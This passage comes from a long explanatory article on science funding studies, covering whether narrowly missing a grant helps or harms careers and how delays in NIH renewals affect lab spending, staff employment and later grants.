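| Narrow winners | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | (20 × 6 + 20 × 2) / 40 = 4 |
| Near misses | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | (30 × 6 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 5 |

Among people who reapplied, near misses are ahead by one point. This is because winners reapplied regardless of how good they were, while near misses reapplied mainly if their work was going well. Statisticians call this collider bias, which arises when a study selects people on something, here reapplication, that depends on both the treatment and the outcome.

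Conservative removal does not help in this example. Forty people reapplied in each group, so the reapplication rates are already equal and there is nobody to remove. If only 5 of the weak near misses had reapplied instead of 10, the near misses would average 5.4 and lead by 1.4. Conservative removal would then drop the five weakest winners and raise the winners' average to 4.3, but the near misses would still lead by 1.1.

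Deleting the worst winners corrects for dropout among the near misses, provided that everyone who reapplied after losing would also have reapplied after winning. The remaining near misses are then a subset of the people who would have stayed in either case, and the remaining winners have at least as good an average as that subset could have had if it had won. Any lead the near misses still have must therefore come from something other than selective dropout.

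The condition fails when some people reapply only because they lost. In the example, 30 strong near misses reapply but only 20 strong winners do, so at least ten strong scientists reapply only because they lost. This could easily happen in practice, because a winner whose grant has years left may not need another one yet, while an equally good near miss has to keep applying. It is less likely over the ten years Wang and colleagues studied, since most winners would have reached the end of their R01s by then and needed to apply again.

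### The replication with six funders

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the two results hold elsewhere, using 109,624 applications to 14 programs. The six funders were the Austrian Science Fund, the Luxembourg National Research Fund, the Wellcome Trust in Britain and three Canadian bodies: the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, and Health Research BC in British Columbia. Using one dataset for both questions rules out the possibility that the original studies differed only because Dutch and American grants differ.

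Among all 40,369 early-career applicants, 26% of winners and 15% of losers went on to win a later-career grant from the same funder. Most of this gap exists because the winners were already stronger applicants. Among the 1,699 applicants closest to the line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later won funding, and Traag and colleagues estimate a probability of about 9% that the true difference favors losers. The average effect of winning is therefore small, far below the 16 percentage points in the Dutch study.

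To study applicants further from the funding line, they fitted a statistical model to every application. In the model, each applicant has an unseen "quality" that influences review scores, citations and the decision to apply again. They used it to estimate the effect of a grant among applicants of equal quality. An applicant of average quality had an estimated 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning a grant, compared with 29% after a refusal. Previous winners' review scores were no better, and if anything slightly worse, though the direction of the difference varied with the funder and the model's assumptions.

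So the advantage came from applying more often, as it partly did in the Netherlands. The replication does not reproduce the higher success rate per application that the Dutch narrow winners had. The difference may come from the rules, because a funder that formally counts past grants gives earlier winners an edge.

The average also hides large differences between funders. In Luxembourg, 46% of narrow winners and 14% of near misses later won funding, a bigger gap than the Dutch one. Traag and colleagues think that one of the fund's programs and its habit of encouraging follow-up applications may partly explain this. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, near misses did better than narrow winners, with 50% later winning funding compared with 38%, possibly because the agency offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants it has refused. Among applicants near the funding line, only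 the Luxembourg gap was statistically clear. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a summary by the Research on Research Institute, which ran the project, reports evidence of the effect "across all funders and countries", which is more than the comparison near the line supports.

### Citations of people who reapplied

Traag and colleagues measured citations as a ratio to the average for papers of the same field and year, so that 1 is average. Near the line, the winners and losers had similar ratios before they first applied. They also had similar ratios afterwards when the comparison included everybody, whether or not they had applied again. The near misses' lead appears only among people who submitted a later-career application five years after the first:

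| Near-line applicants who reapplied | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citation ratio before the first application | 4.24 | 4.79 |
| Citation ratio between the two applications | 3.90 | 6.35 |

The near misses who reapplied had somewhat better records even before they lost, which fits the selection explanation. But that difference is small, could be due to chance, and accounts for less than a quarter of the later gap. If selection explains the rest, it must have happened mainly after the refusal, with near misses reapplying when their recent papers had done well. Their lead had disappeared in papers published after the second application, as one would expect if they had reapplied after an unusually good run. A lasting improvement in their research should still have been visible.

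Traag and colleagues also applied conservative removal and still found a lead for near misses, though a somewhat smaller one. They then simulated 50 programs of 200 applicants each in which earlier funding had no effect on anyone's citations. Winners reapplied at random, and losers reapplied only if they were among the most cited. The simulated near misses came out ahead, and conservative removal could not correct this because too few of the winners who reapplied had equally high citations. The simulation shows that selection could produce the pattern, but not that real applicants behave this way. Traag and colleagues could not test this by following individual papers because their data contained only averages for each person.

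The lead also varied by funder. Near misses who reapplied were ahead at the Austrian, Luxembourg and Canadian health funders, but the difference was statistically clear only in Austria. At the social science council and in British Columbia, narrow winners were ahead by amounts that could be due to chance. No Wellcome Trust applicants near the line went on to apply to its later-career program. When Traag and colleagues looked at reapplication after ten years instead of five, near misses had no lead at any funder.

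Three referees commented on *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* when eLife published it as a reviewed preprint. One thought it should say more plainly that a single funder, the Austrian one, seems to drive the setback effect. Another asked for the full ten-year results and suggested a different explanation. Many funders expect early-career winners to start a new line of research, which takes time to attract citations, so winners might look worse for a few years even if near misses had not improved. Wang and colleagues' data offer some evidence against this, at least at NIH, where narrow winners did no better in years six to ten than in the first five. The third referee found the selection explanation convincing but noted that nobody had explained why Austria was different. The project issued a second version of its working paper in August 2025, but the eLife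 preprint has not been revised in response to the referees.

### How far the replication reaches

Most of the 14 programs had no strict cutoff. Panels discussed the reviewers' scores and could depart from them, so Traag and colleagues estimated where the line probably lay and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. If a panel picked someone for a quality not reflected in the scores, that quality may also have helped the person later, and the comparison would attribute its effect to the grant. The two groups did match closely on age, publications and earlier citations, but the design is still weaker than the Dutch one, where a strict rule decided every case.

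The data also track people only within one funder, so an Austrian applicant who narrowly missed a grant and later won a European one, or moved to Germany and won one there, looks the same as someone who gave up. Traag and colleagues point out that this may exaggerate the advantage of early winners if rejected applicants are less likely to return to the same funder. It could also affect the citation result, because people who return to the funder that refused them may be an unusual group, and the data don't show how those who went elsewhere fared.

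NIH was not among the six funders, so the replication cannot show that selection produced the result at NIH. Selection also does not easily explain the lead that Wang and colleagues found over ten years, or the one they found among all scientists who were still publishing. But the p-values in the American data are borderline, and the replication found no lead when everyone was counted. Most of the lead probably comes from selection, though a small real benefit for some people remains possible.

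### What is left of "what doesn't kill me makes me stronger"

Only part of the claim has held up, namely that scientists who narrowly miss a grant and keep going do at least as well as narrow winners. So for a young scientist deciding whether to apply again, a near miss is a poor guide to their ability. The evidence doesn't show that those who missed would have done worse had they won.

Even if the American estimates are exactly right, near misses as a group gained very little. About 11% fewer near misses than narrow winners remained in the system, and those who did published about 19% more hit papers each. Together they produced roughly 6% more hit papers than the narrow winners (0.89 × 1.19 ≈ 1.06), or slightly less if the 11% is in percentage points. That difference is well within the margin of error. The calculation understates the group's output by assuming that those who left never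 wrote another hit paper, but it also assumes that the 19% estimate is accurate.

A newer British study also found no benefit from losing. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 people who reached the final panel for Medical Research Council early-career awards between 2006 and 2016. They weighted the 408 winners and 406 losers to match on age, earlier papers, previous funding and other characteristics, and included people whether or not they applied again. Winners later brought in more research income, but the two groups did not differ in publications or citations.

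Among women, however, winners' papers were cited more than losers' papers, while there was no difference among men. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that protected time and maternity provision may help explain this, since 14 of the 24 women they interviewed had taken maternity leave during their award. They tested many outcomes, so the finding needs to be replicated. They also excluded 45 losers who won a similar award from another funder. These were probably among the strongest losers, so excluding them would tend to make winning look more valuable than it was.

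The evidence that losing harms later careers is stronger than the evidence that it helps, although the size of the harm varies. In *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) studied an even earlier award, the same NIH postdoctoral fellowship that Jacob and Lefgren studied, and matched fellows with similar unsuccessful applicants. Winning the fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and the chance of a major independent grant such as an R01 by 2.6 to 4.6 points. A committee of space physicists, in *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), interprets the Dutch and NIH studies together as a sign that one missed opportunity can permanently alter a career. The evidence supports that for some people, though the average effect was too small to detect at most of the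 six funders in the replication.

Because much of the harm comes from people not applying again, funders may be able to reduce it at little expense. Bol and colleagues propose telling rejected applicants how close they came to the line, so that those who just missed don't mistake bad luck for a lack of promise. Traag and colleagues suggest targeted feedback, help with the next application, or a faster route for highly ranked proposals that just missed out. Neither group tested its proposals. Advice to reapply also helps only people who can wait for the next round, and an established investigator who has lost a renewal may have staff to pay in the meantime.

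## Spending and staff when a renewal is delayed

A lab must still pay its staff when a grant renewal is late. Two studies followed NIH labs during these delays. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) used university accounts to measure the labs' monthly spending. Tham and colleagues used tax and census records to follow the staff for the next five years. In labs with a single R01, spending fell sharply for several months, and some of the staff never returned to paid work in the United States. The number of papers credited to the labs' grants barely changed.

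### Delays as a natural experiment

NIH eventually renewed every grant in these studies, so reviewers had approved all the labs and only the timing of the money differed. Comparing delayed labs with labs renewed on time avoids the main problem with comparing winners and losers, which is that reviewers approved only the winners. Among R01s renewed between fiscal 2005 and 2018, a little over 20% had a gap of more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days.

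Some renewal delays have causes outside the lab. Tham and colleagues compared the date Congress passed the budget with the average start date of NIH grants for each year from 1998 to 2018. New and renewed grants started later in years when the budget was late, but grants in the middle of their term did not. Lapses also jumped in fiscal 1996, when the government shut down twice. More than 40% of the R01s renewed that year at the National Cancer Institute had a gap, compared with just over 10% at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Staff shortages at the institutes can also delay grants. According to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies*, one institute warned that it could leave as much as $500 million unspent because it had too few people to process grants.

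Other delays depend on the application. A resubmission takes time, and NIH may fund its preferred projects first. Delays are therefore not random, and labs with and without them could differ in ways that affect their staff.

### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences allows the two groups to differ, provided that the difference between them would have stayed the same without the delay. Tham and colleagues publish enough raw numbers to work through an example. It uses the share of staff from single-R01 labs who had no earnings in the United States, whether from an employer or from self-employment:

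| Share with no US earnings | Year before the grant ended | Five years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs renewed on time | 4.2% | 12.3% | +8.1 points |
| Delayed labs | 3.4% | 13.8% | +10.4 points |
| Difference | −0.8 | +1.5 | **+2.3 points** |

Five years after the grant ended, staff from delayed labs were 1.5 percentage points more likely to have no US earnings than staff from labs renewed on time. Before the delay they had been 0.8 points less likely, so the gap moved by 2.3 points. Even among staff from labs renewed on time, the share with no US earnings rose by 8.1 points. Most people in a lab are there temporarily, and some later go abroad or stop working.

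The published estimates refine this calculation. Tham and colleagues grouped staff by the year their lab's grant ended, made the comparison within each group and averaged the results, so that nobody whose grant had just ended was compared with someone whose grant had years to run. They also dropped people from the comparison group if they had been through a lapse within two years of the date in question. They estimated that a delay raised the chance of having no US earnings by 3.0 percentage points on average over the following years (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.3).

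Nobody can test directly whether the two groups would have moved in parallel without the delay, but the five years before the grant ended offer a partial check. In those years the estimated differences between the groups never exceeded 1.3 points and were never distinguishable from zero. The margins of error were two to three points, though, so a drift nearly as large as the effect could have gone unnoticed. The timing is more persuasive, because a slow drift would not produce a sudden jump. The estimate rose from −0.1 points in the year before the grant ended to 2.9 points in the year it ended, and it stayed between 2.5 and 3.8 points for the next five years.

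The labs were also similar in most other ways. Delayed single-R01 labs averaged 8.5 people, and those renewed on time averaged 7.7. Both groups received about half a million dollars a year from NIH and had nearly the same mix of faculty, trainees and other staff. The exception was that the delayed labs published more papers, as described earlier.

### What happens to spending

Tham used the accounts of 31 universities, which record every payment from a research grant. His sample had 356 renewals in labs with a single R01 (72 delayed) and 693 in labs with more than one (165 delayed). He followed each lab from a year before the old grant ended to a year after.

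Labs normally increase their spending during the first year of a grant, keep it steady and then reduce it in the last year. Tham compared delayed labs with other labs whose grants were also ending, because this normal decline would look like an effect of the delay if they were compared with labs in the middle of a grant.

Among labs with a single R01, those whose renewals were delayed began spending less than those renewed on time about three months before the old grant ended. Their spending was lowest shortly after the grant ended, at 96% below that of labs renewed on time, and took about nine months to catch up. From three months before the grant ended to a year after, they spent 52% less in total.

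Part of the early divergence comes from labs renewed on time spending ahead of the new grant. NIH lets investigators ask to spend money up to 90 days before a new grant starts, and a university administrator told Tham that labs did so "quite often". Only a lab that knows its renewal is coming can start spending early.

The 96% figure is compatible with many labs stopping their spending completely while others kept going, and it does not mean that a typical lab cut 96 cents of every dollar. Tham analyzed spending on a scale close to a logarithm, which gives great weight to labs that stop spending altogether. For example, suppose 100 labs each spend $17,100 a month, the median in his data for a single-R01 lab a year before its grant ended. If 31 of them stop completely and the other 69 spend as before, total spending falls by 31%, but the average on Tham's scale falls by an amount that converts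 to about 96%. The real labs probably did not divide so neatly.

Most of the drop in spending came from payroll, which made up about four fifths of a single-R01 lab's spending before the lapse. In the month after the grant ended, delayed labs paid 87% fewer people from their NIH grants. Payments to suppliers fell by as much as 93% and recovered more slowly than payroll, possibly because labs rebuild their teams before they restock.

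Tham also tracked individual employees, recording only whether a grant paid them in a given month, which avoids the problem with the scale. A year after the old grant ended, postdocs from delayed single-R01 labs were still 13 percentage points less likely than their counterparts to be paid by any grant. The gap was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff.

Someone who comes off a grant may still have a job, because students can teach and a university can pay salaries from its own funds, which do not appear in the data. But the administrator thought universities were more willing to pay for live animals and other essentials than for people.

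### Why the papers barely change

Tham then looked for an effect on publications, using NIH records for a much larger set of 10,890 renewals in single-R01 labs, 1,956 of them delayed. He counted papers credited to the investigator's NIH grants and published from four years before the old grant ended to five years after. Delays changed the count by about 0.2%, and labs with several R01s also showed no clear effect.

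He describes these estimates as too imprecise to settle whether delays reduce output, but his published margin of error is fairly narrow. For single-R01 labs, it runs from roughly a 3% fall in output to a 3% rise, which rules out a fall anywhere near as large as the drop in spending.

Tham offers three possible reasons. Delays may do little harm, because scientists can use the time to write and think. Universities may cover the funding gap at their own expense. Or papers may be too crude a measure, since a delay's effect could be spread over several years of papers.

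Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022) provide evidence on the third reason in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*. They linked payrolls at 72 university campuses to the papers that everyone on those payrolls wrote, and compared each of 10,202 labs with itself in years when it had more or less NIH money. An extra $100,000 was associated with about 0.8 more papers, and more than half of that increase came in the third year after the money arrived. Only about 0.12 of those papers acknowledged the lab's grants, and most of the rest did not list the principal investigator as an author.

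Sattari and colleagues' method is weaker than a comparison at the funding line. They checked whether papers rose before the money came and found only a weak relationship, but they accept that NIH may give more to labs that are about to do well, which would make the estimate too high. Another reason for caution is that, at 0.8 papers per $100,000, an R01 worth $1.7 million would produce about 14 papers, whereas Jacob and Lefgren found about one. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Jacob and Lefgren looked only at the applicant's own papers, and applicants who narrowly missed funding often found other support. Sattari and colleagues counted the papers of everyone the lab had employed, including work they did elsewhere. More than half of the papers by the labs' postdocs and graduate students came out after they had left.

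Even so, the estimates show why the effect of a delay could be hard to find in Tham's data. A lab that normally spends $17,100 a month and cuts its spending by 52% for 16 months spends about $142,000 less in total. In the data of Sattari and colleagues, that much direct spending corresponds to about $245,000 of NIH funding, because grants also pay for overhead. Losing that much funding would mean about two fewer papers in total from everyone connected with the lab, but only 0.3 fewer papers that acknowledged its grants. For an investigator with ten such papers in five years, that is a 3% fall, which is at the edge of what Tham could detect. This rough calculation treats late money as lost, but it suggests that a count of the investigator's papers would miss most of the damage, because the people who wrote the others had often left the lab.

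Sattari and colleagues also found that labs spent 68% of their direct costs and three quarters of any additional money on employees.

### Where the staff went

Tham and colleagues took up the question of what became of those employees. The effects differed by job:

| Staff of delayed labs, compared with labs renewed on time | Chance of no US earnings | Earnings of those who kept working in the US |
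|---|---|---|
| All staff, single R01 | +3.0 points | −20% |
| Postdocs and graduate students | +6.1 points | −20% |
| Technicians, staff scientists, undergraduates and others | +2.6 points | −34% |
| Faculty | +0.3 points | −5% (not clearly different from zero) |
| All staff, several R01s | −0.9 points (not clearly different from zero) | −6% (borderline) |

Tham and colleagues describe the overall 3.0-point effect as an increase of almost 40%. They calculate this relative to the 8.1-point rise among staff of labs renewed on time, which is an unusual baseline. Relative to the 12.3% of those staff who had no US earnings after five years, the increase is about a quarter. Either increase is large for a gap that typically lasted about three months. The effect is roughly a third the size of motherhood's effect on whether people with biology PhDs work in the United States.

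Slightly more than half of the additional people with no US earnings were missing from the 2020 census, which suggests that they had left the country for good. Among postdocs and graduate students, the share was about 70%. Some of those who were counted may have left and come back before April 2020. The census also misses some residents, but a separate comparison also suggests that people left. Staff from delayed labs were about 3 percentage points less likely to appear in a later census.

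More surprisingly, the effect was clearer for people born in the United States, at 3.5 points, than for those born abroad, at 1.8. The true effect for foreign-born staff could be anywhere from a 3-point fall to a 6-point rise, so the two groups may not differ at all. Tham and colleagues think visas may explain any difference, because a postdoc who needs a job to stay in the country has a strong reason to find another one, and universities can sponsor visas that companies can't. Among those who did drop out of US work because of a delay, nearly all the foreign-born had left the country, while about 70% of the US-born were still there.

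It is harder to say how many of these people gave up science. About 87% of the increase in people with no US earnings came from people who also published nothing in a given year. Tham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these people were publishing less. But about half the staff in these labs were technicians, undergraduates and others, many of whom would not have published in a given year even with continued funding. The 87% figure therefore suggests that few of those who left the US payroll were running productive research programs abroad, but it is weaker evidence that a delay made people stop publishing. The 96% figure for postdocs and graduate students is more informative because publishing is part of their job, though even they don't publish every year.

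Among staff with US earnings in every year from the year before the grant ended to five years after, those from delayed labs earned about 15% less than their counterparts after one year and 38% less after five, with the gap averaging about 20%. They were more likely to move to a new university job but no more likely to move to a new job in industry, so they don't seem to have left for better-paid work. The gap may have widened because displaced postdocs took another postdoc position, while those whose labs kept their money moved on to permanent jobs.

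The earnings result is less certain than the employment one, because delays affect who stays in the sample. If the people who left for foreign jobs would have earned well at home, leaving them out makes the effect of a delay look worse than it is. Tham and colleagues calculated that, for the true effect to be zero, delayed staff outside the sample would have to earn more than three times as much as their counterparts. That is unlikely, but a smaller bias is plausible.

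Faculty were largely unaffected, as their contracts would suggest, but they were about 4 percentage points less likely to be at the same university, so a delay may have led a few of them to move. This group includes all faculty paid from the lab's grants, not only the principal investigator.

### The protection of a second grant

In labs with two or more R01s, a delay had no detectable effect on whether staff kept working. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.6 to 0.8 points, which excludes the 3-point rise in single-R01 labs. The accounts suggest that these labs moved salaries to another grant, as the investigators had described. Their total spending stayed stable, and they paid about 22% fewer people in the month after the grant ended, compared with 87% fewer in single-R01 labs.

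The protection that a second R01 gave labs is probably the most useful finding in the two studies, but second grants were not assigned at random. Labs with several R01s had 15 to 17 people, twice as many as single-R01 labs, and more than twice the NIH funding. Their investigators may also have had more bargaining power with their universities. If so, some of the protection would come from being an established lab rather than from the grant itself. The spending data support an effect of the grant itself, because money from other NIH grants kept coming in, but they don't rule out an effect of being established.

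Tham and colleagues also counted grants awarded up to a year after the old one ended, so an investigator who had one R01 at the time of the lapse and won another eight months later counts as having several. They reason, fairly, that the application must have gone in before the lapse. But this limits the single-R01 group to investigators who did not win a second grant within that year, and the 3-point estimate applies only to their labs.

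The protection may not extend to pay. Tham and colleagues describe the earnings of staff in labs with several R01s as mostly unaffected, and the average fall was only 6%. But the earnings gap grew from almost nothing in the first year to 11% in the fourth and 17% in the fifth. The fifth-year gap is statistically significant, though it could be due to chance, given how many estimates the study contains. If it is real, a second grant preserves jobs but does not fully protect careers.

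### Short gaps and long ones

Longer funding gaps did not do more damage than shorter ones, although they should have if the missing money were the cause. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the chance of having no US earnings by 4.5 percentage points, while gaps of more than 90 days raised it by 1.1 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Earnings fell by similar amounts in both groups.

The difference between 4.5 and 1.1 is within the margin of error, so longer gaps may well be as bad as shorter ones, and there is no sign that they are worse. Tham and colleagues conclude that universities can't bridge even a short gap.

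Another possibility is that staff respond more to uncertainty than to the length of the gap. Some start looking for other jobs before the money runs out, and one investigator interviewed for the study lost a technician this way. If uncertainty is the main cause, the harm comes early and the length of the lapse matters little. The comparison would then understate the total harm done by the renewal system, because labs renewed on time may have lost staff too.

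### Other explanations for the effect

Poor quality in the delayed labs is an unlikely explanation for the effects on employment and earnings. The delayed labs had the stronger publication record, and the results were similar when Tham and colleagues compared labs whose renewals had needed the same number of attempts. The effect on employment hardly changed, from 3.0 to 3.2 points, and the fall in earnings shrank slightly. The number of attempts is a crude substitute for reviewers' scores, which would be the best test but are confidential.

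A delay may coincide with other problems, such as a department in financial trouble or an investigator who misses deadlines. To test for this, Tham and colleagues compared staff in delayed single-R01 labs with staff in delayed labs that had several R01s. Both groups had been through a lapse, so any trouble that usually comes with one should affect both. Staff in single-R01 labs were still 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to have no US earnings in each of the following years. The comparison can't rule out problems that a large lab could absorb and a small one couldn't.

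A third possibility is that the delay only hastened departures that were coming anyway, since most postdocs and students leave within a few years. This is largely what happened with university jobs. Staff from delayed labs were about 5 percentage points less likely to work at a US university in the year the grant ended, but the difference had almost disappeared two years later because staff from the other labs had left by then. The rise in people with no US earnings did not fade in the same way, so the delay seems to have changed where a smaller number of people ended up.

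As of June 2026, RePEc, an index of economics research, listed only working-paper versions of Tham and colleagues' study. The study had therefore not yet been through a journal's peer review, unlike Tham's study of spending. Few other researchers could check the results because the tax records are confidential.

### How much of the loss is due to delays

Tham and colleagues estimate that delays account for about 5% of the research staff with no US earnings. They multiply the effect of a delay by the share of staff who had one, and divide by the share of all staff with no US earnings at the end of the period:

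$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.2}{0.125} = 0.048$$

In a group of 1,000 staff, 200 would be in delayed labs, and the delay would leave 6 of them (3%) without US work. Altogether, 125 of the 1,000 would have no US earnings, so the delay would account for 4.8% of that group.

The abstract describes this as a share of US nonemployment "in our data" and as meaningful for the national scientific workforce. But the 3-point effect applies only to labs with a single R01, and the study's 12.5% matches the figure for those labs. These labs employed about 4,200 of the roughly 17,700 people in the study. The other 13,500 worked in labs with several R01s, where delays had no detectable effect on employment and about 15% of staff had no US earnings after five years. Including them leaves the number of people pushed out by delays at about 25 but raises the number without US earnings from about 525 to about 2,550,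 so delays account for about 1% of the total.

That is a small share of the national problem, but it comes from a minor administrative fault that affects only a fifth of renewals. It also falls heavily on a few people. A delay raises the risk by 6 points for a postdoc in a single-R01 lab.

### What delayed renewals can't show about refused ones

Every lab in these studies regained its funding, so the results don't directly show what happens to staff when a renewal fails. A lab with no prospect of renewal probably loses at least as many people, since its payroll doesn't recover after nine months. It is unclear how much greater the losses are, but the effect shouldn't simply be scaled up, because long lapses did no more measurable harm than short ones. Staff who know that the grant is gone may be better placed than those still waiting for it, since they can start looking for work at once.

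The samples also leave out the labs that suffered most. Both studies include only grants that NIH renewed in the same fiscal year in which they expired. They therefore exclude labs that needed another full year to win renewal, as well as labs that lost staff while waiting, produced too little to convince reviewers and failed on the second attempt. One investigator compared running a lab to surfing, because once a lab falls behind the wave, "you don't have people and can't produce data". If delays often lead to rejection in this way, some of their worst effects are missing from studies of renewed grants.

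## What happens to investigators whose renewals fail

Tham's studies leave out the labs that never won their renewals, but NIH keeps a record of every application, so researchers can follow those labs' principal investigators through later competitions. In one such study, more than half of the first-time grant holders later won another large NIH grant. Others went years without one, and some stopped applying, though it is much harder to tell whether a refusal was the reason.

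### From a lost renewal to the next grant

NIGMS (2015) counted how many of the R01s it first awarded in fiscal 2004 to 2007 had been renewed at least once by the end of fiscal 2014, including renewals won on a second attempt. New investigators had renewed 36% of their grants. Established investigators had renewed 30% of their new projects and 46% of all their projects. The second figure is higher because it includes grants that had already been renewed, which are more likely to be renewed again. These figures reflect a lab's eventual chances of renewal better than yearly success rates do, but they count a grant as not renewed even if its holder never applied for renewal. The failure rate among new investigators who did apply was therefore lower than 64%.

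An investigator who loses a renewal can still win a new grant for a different project. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who received their first R01, or a comparably large grant, from NIAID between fiscal 2003 and 2010, and tracked all their later applications for such grants, to any NIH institute, up to 2016. Of these scientists, 57% won at least one more, either a renewal or a new grant, and the other 43% (641 people) won none.

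The two studies together give a rough estimate of how often investigators who don't renew their first grant win a new one. If 36 of every 100 first-time grant holders at NIAID renewed their grants, as at NIGMS, then another 21 must have won a new grant without a renewal. That is about a third of the 64 who never renewed. The estimate is rough because the two institutes may differ.

The 57% is probably an underestimate of how many eventually succeed. Haggerty and Fenton could follow people who started in 2003 for 13 years, but those who started in 2010 for only six, little longer than the first grant. But NIAID's investigators may do better than most. Among an earlier group of scientists who won their first R01-type grant between 1986 and 2003, it took 15 years for half of NIAID's to drop out, compared with 10 years at the other institutes.

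### When investigators stop applying

Investigators who won no further grant stopped applying for large NIH grants after five years on average. The steepest drop in applicants came between the fourth and fifth years, when a first R01 typically ends. Within five years of their first award, 45% of these investigators had stopped applying, compared with 6% of those who won another grant.

A failed renewal can't explain all of these exits, because 174 of the 641 never applied for another large NIH grant. They may have moved to a company, found other funders or decided that they had no chance. Haggerty and Fenton note that little has been published about scientists who leave academic research by choice.

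The remaining 467 applied at least once more and failed. Their last application typically came about 5.4 years after their first award. That is roughly how long it takes to finish a first grant, fail to renew it and fail again with a resubmission, so many seem to have stopped applying soon after the money ran out. Some may have applied again after 2016, when the study ended.

### Who wins another grant

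Haggerty and Fenton compared the people who won another grant with those who didn't. All the figures below are medians, and all except age cover only people who applied again:

| | Won another grant | Won none |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first grant | 40 | 43 |
| Percentile score of first grant (lower is better) | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Time from first grant to next application | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Applications per year | 1.1 | 0.8 |
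| Applications that reviewers rejected without discussion | 33% | 50% |
| Applications that were renewals | 17% | 10% |

Haggerty and Fenton conclude that successful investigators were tenacious and developed better grant-writing skills. That may be true, but several of these differences partly result from winning. NIH funds only applications that reviewers have discussed, so an investigator who submitted two applications and won a grant with one can't have had more than half rejected without discussion. An investigator who wins a second grant also has another project to renew later, which raises the share of renewals. Winners would do better on these measures even if both groups had started out equally skilled.

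Differences that existed before the next competition are more informative. The winners' first grants had scored slightly better, but once Haggerty and Fenton adjusted for the other factors, the first score no longer clearly predicted success. Age still predicted it, for reasons they couldn't explain. So did the investigator's institution. At the 21 US institutions with the most first-time grant holders, 70% won another grant, compared with 47% at institutions with five or fewer. Larger institutions may offer more help or attract stronger scientists. Only 26% of investigators at foreign institutions won another grant.

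NIAID gave some scientists their first award as an exception, even though their scores missed its more generous cutoff for new investigators. Of these, 48% won another grant, compared with 60% of those who met the cutoff. This conflicts with the NIGMS finding that first grants with weak scores were renewed about as often as those with strong ones. The difference may come from how the two institutes chose their exceptions or from what they counted, since NIGMS counted only renewals of the same project.

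Women and men did about equally well, at 57% and 58%. *Women Maintain NIH Funding Similar to Men* (Grens) describes a larger analysis of nearly 35,000 NIH grant holders between 1991 and 2010, which also found that they kept their funding at roughly the same rates, although women applied for fewer grants.

### How long the gaps last

Gillen, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators*, measured how long investigators went without money. They used NIH's public list of awards to study researchers in the clinical departments of medical schools, such as surgery and psychiatry, from fiscal 2011 to 2021. They ranked 5,408 investigators by how much NIH money they had in 2011, divided them into quarters, and looked for years in which each person received no award. They then repeated the analysis for 2,654 investigators using R01s alone:

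| Funding in 2011 | At least a year with no NIH award | Average longest gap | At least a year with no R01 | Average longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 27% | 2.2 years | 50% | 2.4 years |
| Second quarter | 49% | 2.5 years | 66% | 2.8 years |
| Third quarter | 62% | 2.7 years | 75% | 3.0 years |
| Bottom quarter | 75% | 3.1 years | 74% | 3.1 years |

The 75% at the bottom of the first column mostly describes investigators with smaller awards, since those in that quarter averaged only 0.1 R01s each. The R01 columns better reflect a lab facing renewal. In the bottom two quarters, investigators held an average of one R01 in 2011, and about three quarters of them later went at least a year without any. In the top quarter, where the average was 2.4, only half did. This fits Tham and colleagues' finding that a second grant protects a lab's staff, but the difference would be expected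 anyway, since someone with two R01s has to lose both to have none.

These gaps are also much longer than those in Tham's studies, which covered only labs that won their renewal in the same fiscal year the old grant ended. Most of the investigators Gillen and colleagues describe were probably refused a renewal or never sought one, and had to win other funding.

The study by Gillen and colleagues also has a serious gap, because it includes only investigators who had funding in both 2011 and 2021. An investigator who lost a grant in 2014 and never won another isn't in the data, so everyone in the sample who lost funding also got it back.

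Suppose, for example, that NIH funds 100 investigators in 2011. Over the next ten years, 40 never lose their funding, 30 lose it for two years and return, and 30 lose it and never return. Gillen and colleagues' method would drop the last 30 and find two-year gaps for 30 of the remaining 70 (43%). But 60 of the original 100 lost their funding, and half of those never got it back.

The published figures therefore likely understate how many investigators lose funding and for how long. They may also understate the disadvantage of poorly funded investigators. Gillen and colleagues removed people before forming the quarters, so if investigators with little money were more likely to disappear, the bottom quarter contains the more resilient ones. Some of those who disappeared had retired, and the data don't distinguish them from people who couldn't get another grant.

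Other features of the study make gaps look longer or more common than they were. NIH's list shows the fiscal year in which it made each award, and an award made late in one year pays for work in the next. Suppose a lab receives its last yearly installment in September 2015 and its next grant in October 2016. It has no award in fiscal 2016, which runs from October 2015 to September 2016, so the study counts a one-year gap, although the lab was without money for only about a month. This mainly affects one-year gaps, and 63% of the investigators with a gap had one of at least two years. The study also measures only each person's longest gap, so shorter ones don't lower the average. Gillen and colleagues couldn't see money from foundations, or tell whether a doctor had chosen to spend a few years treating patients.

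### The chances of getting back in

NIH calls investigators "at-risk" if they will have no NIH funding the following year unless they win some now. The group includes many investigators whose renewals failed. Some at-risk investigators are nearing the end of a grant, and others lost theirs years ago.

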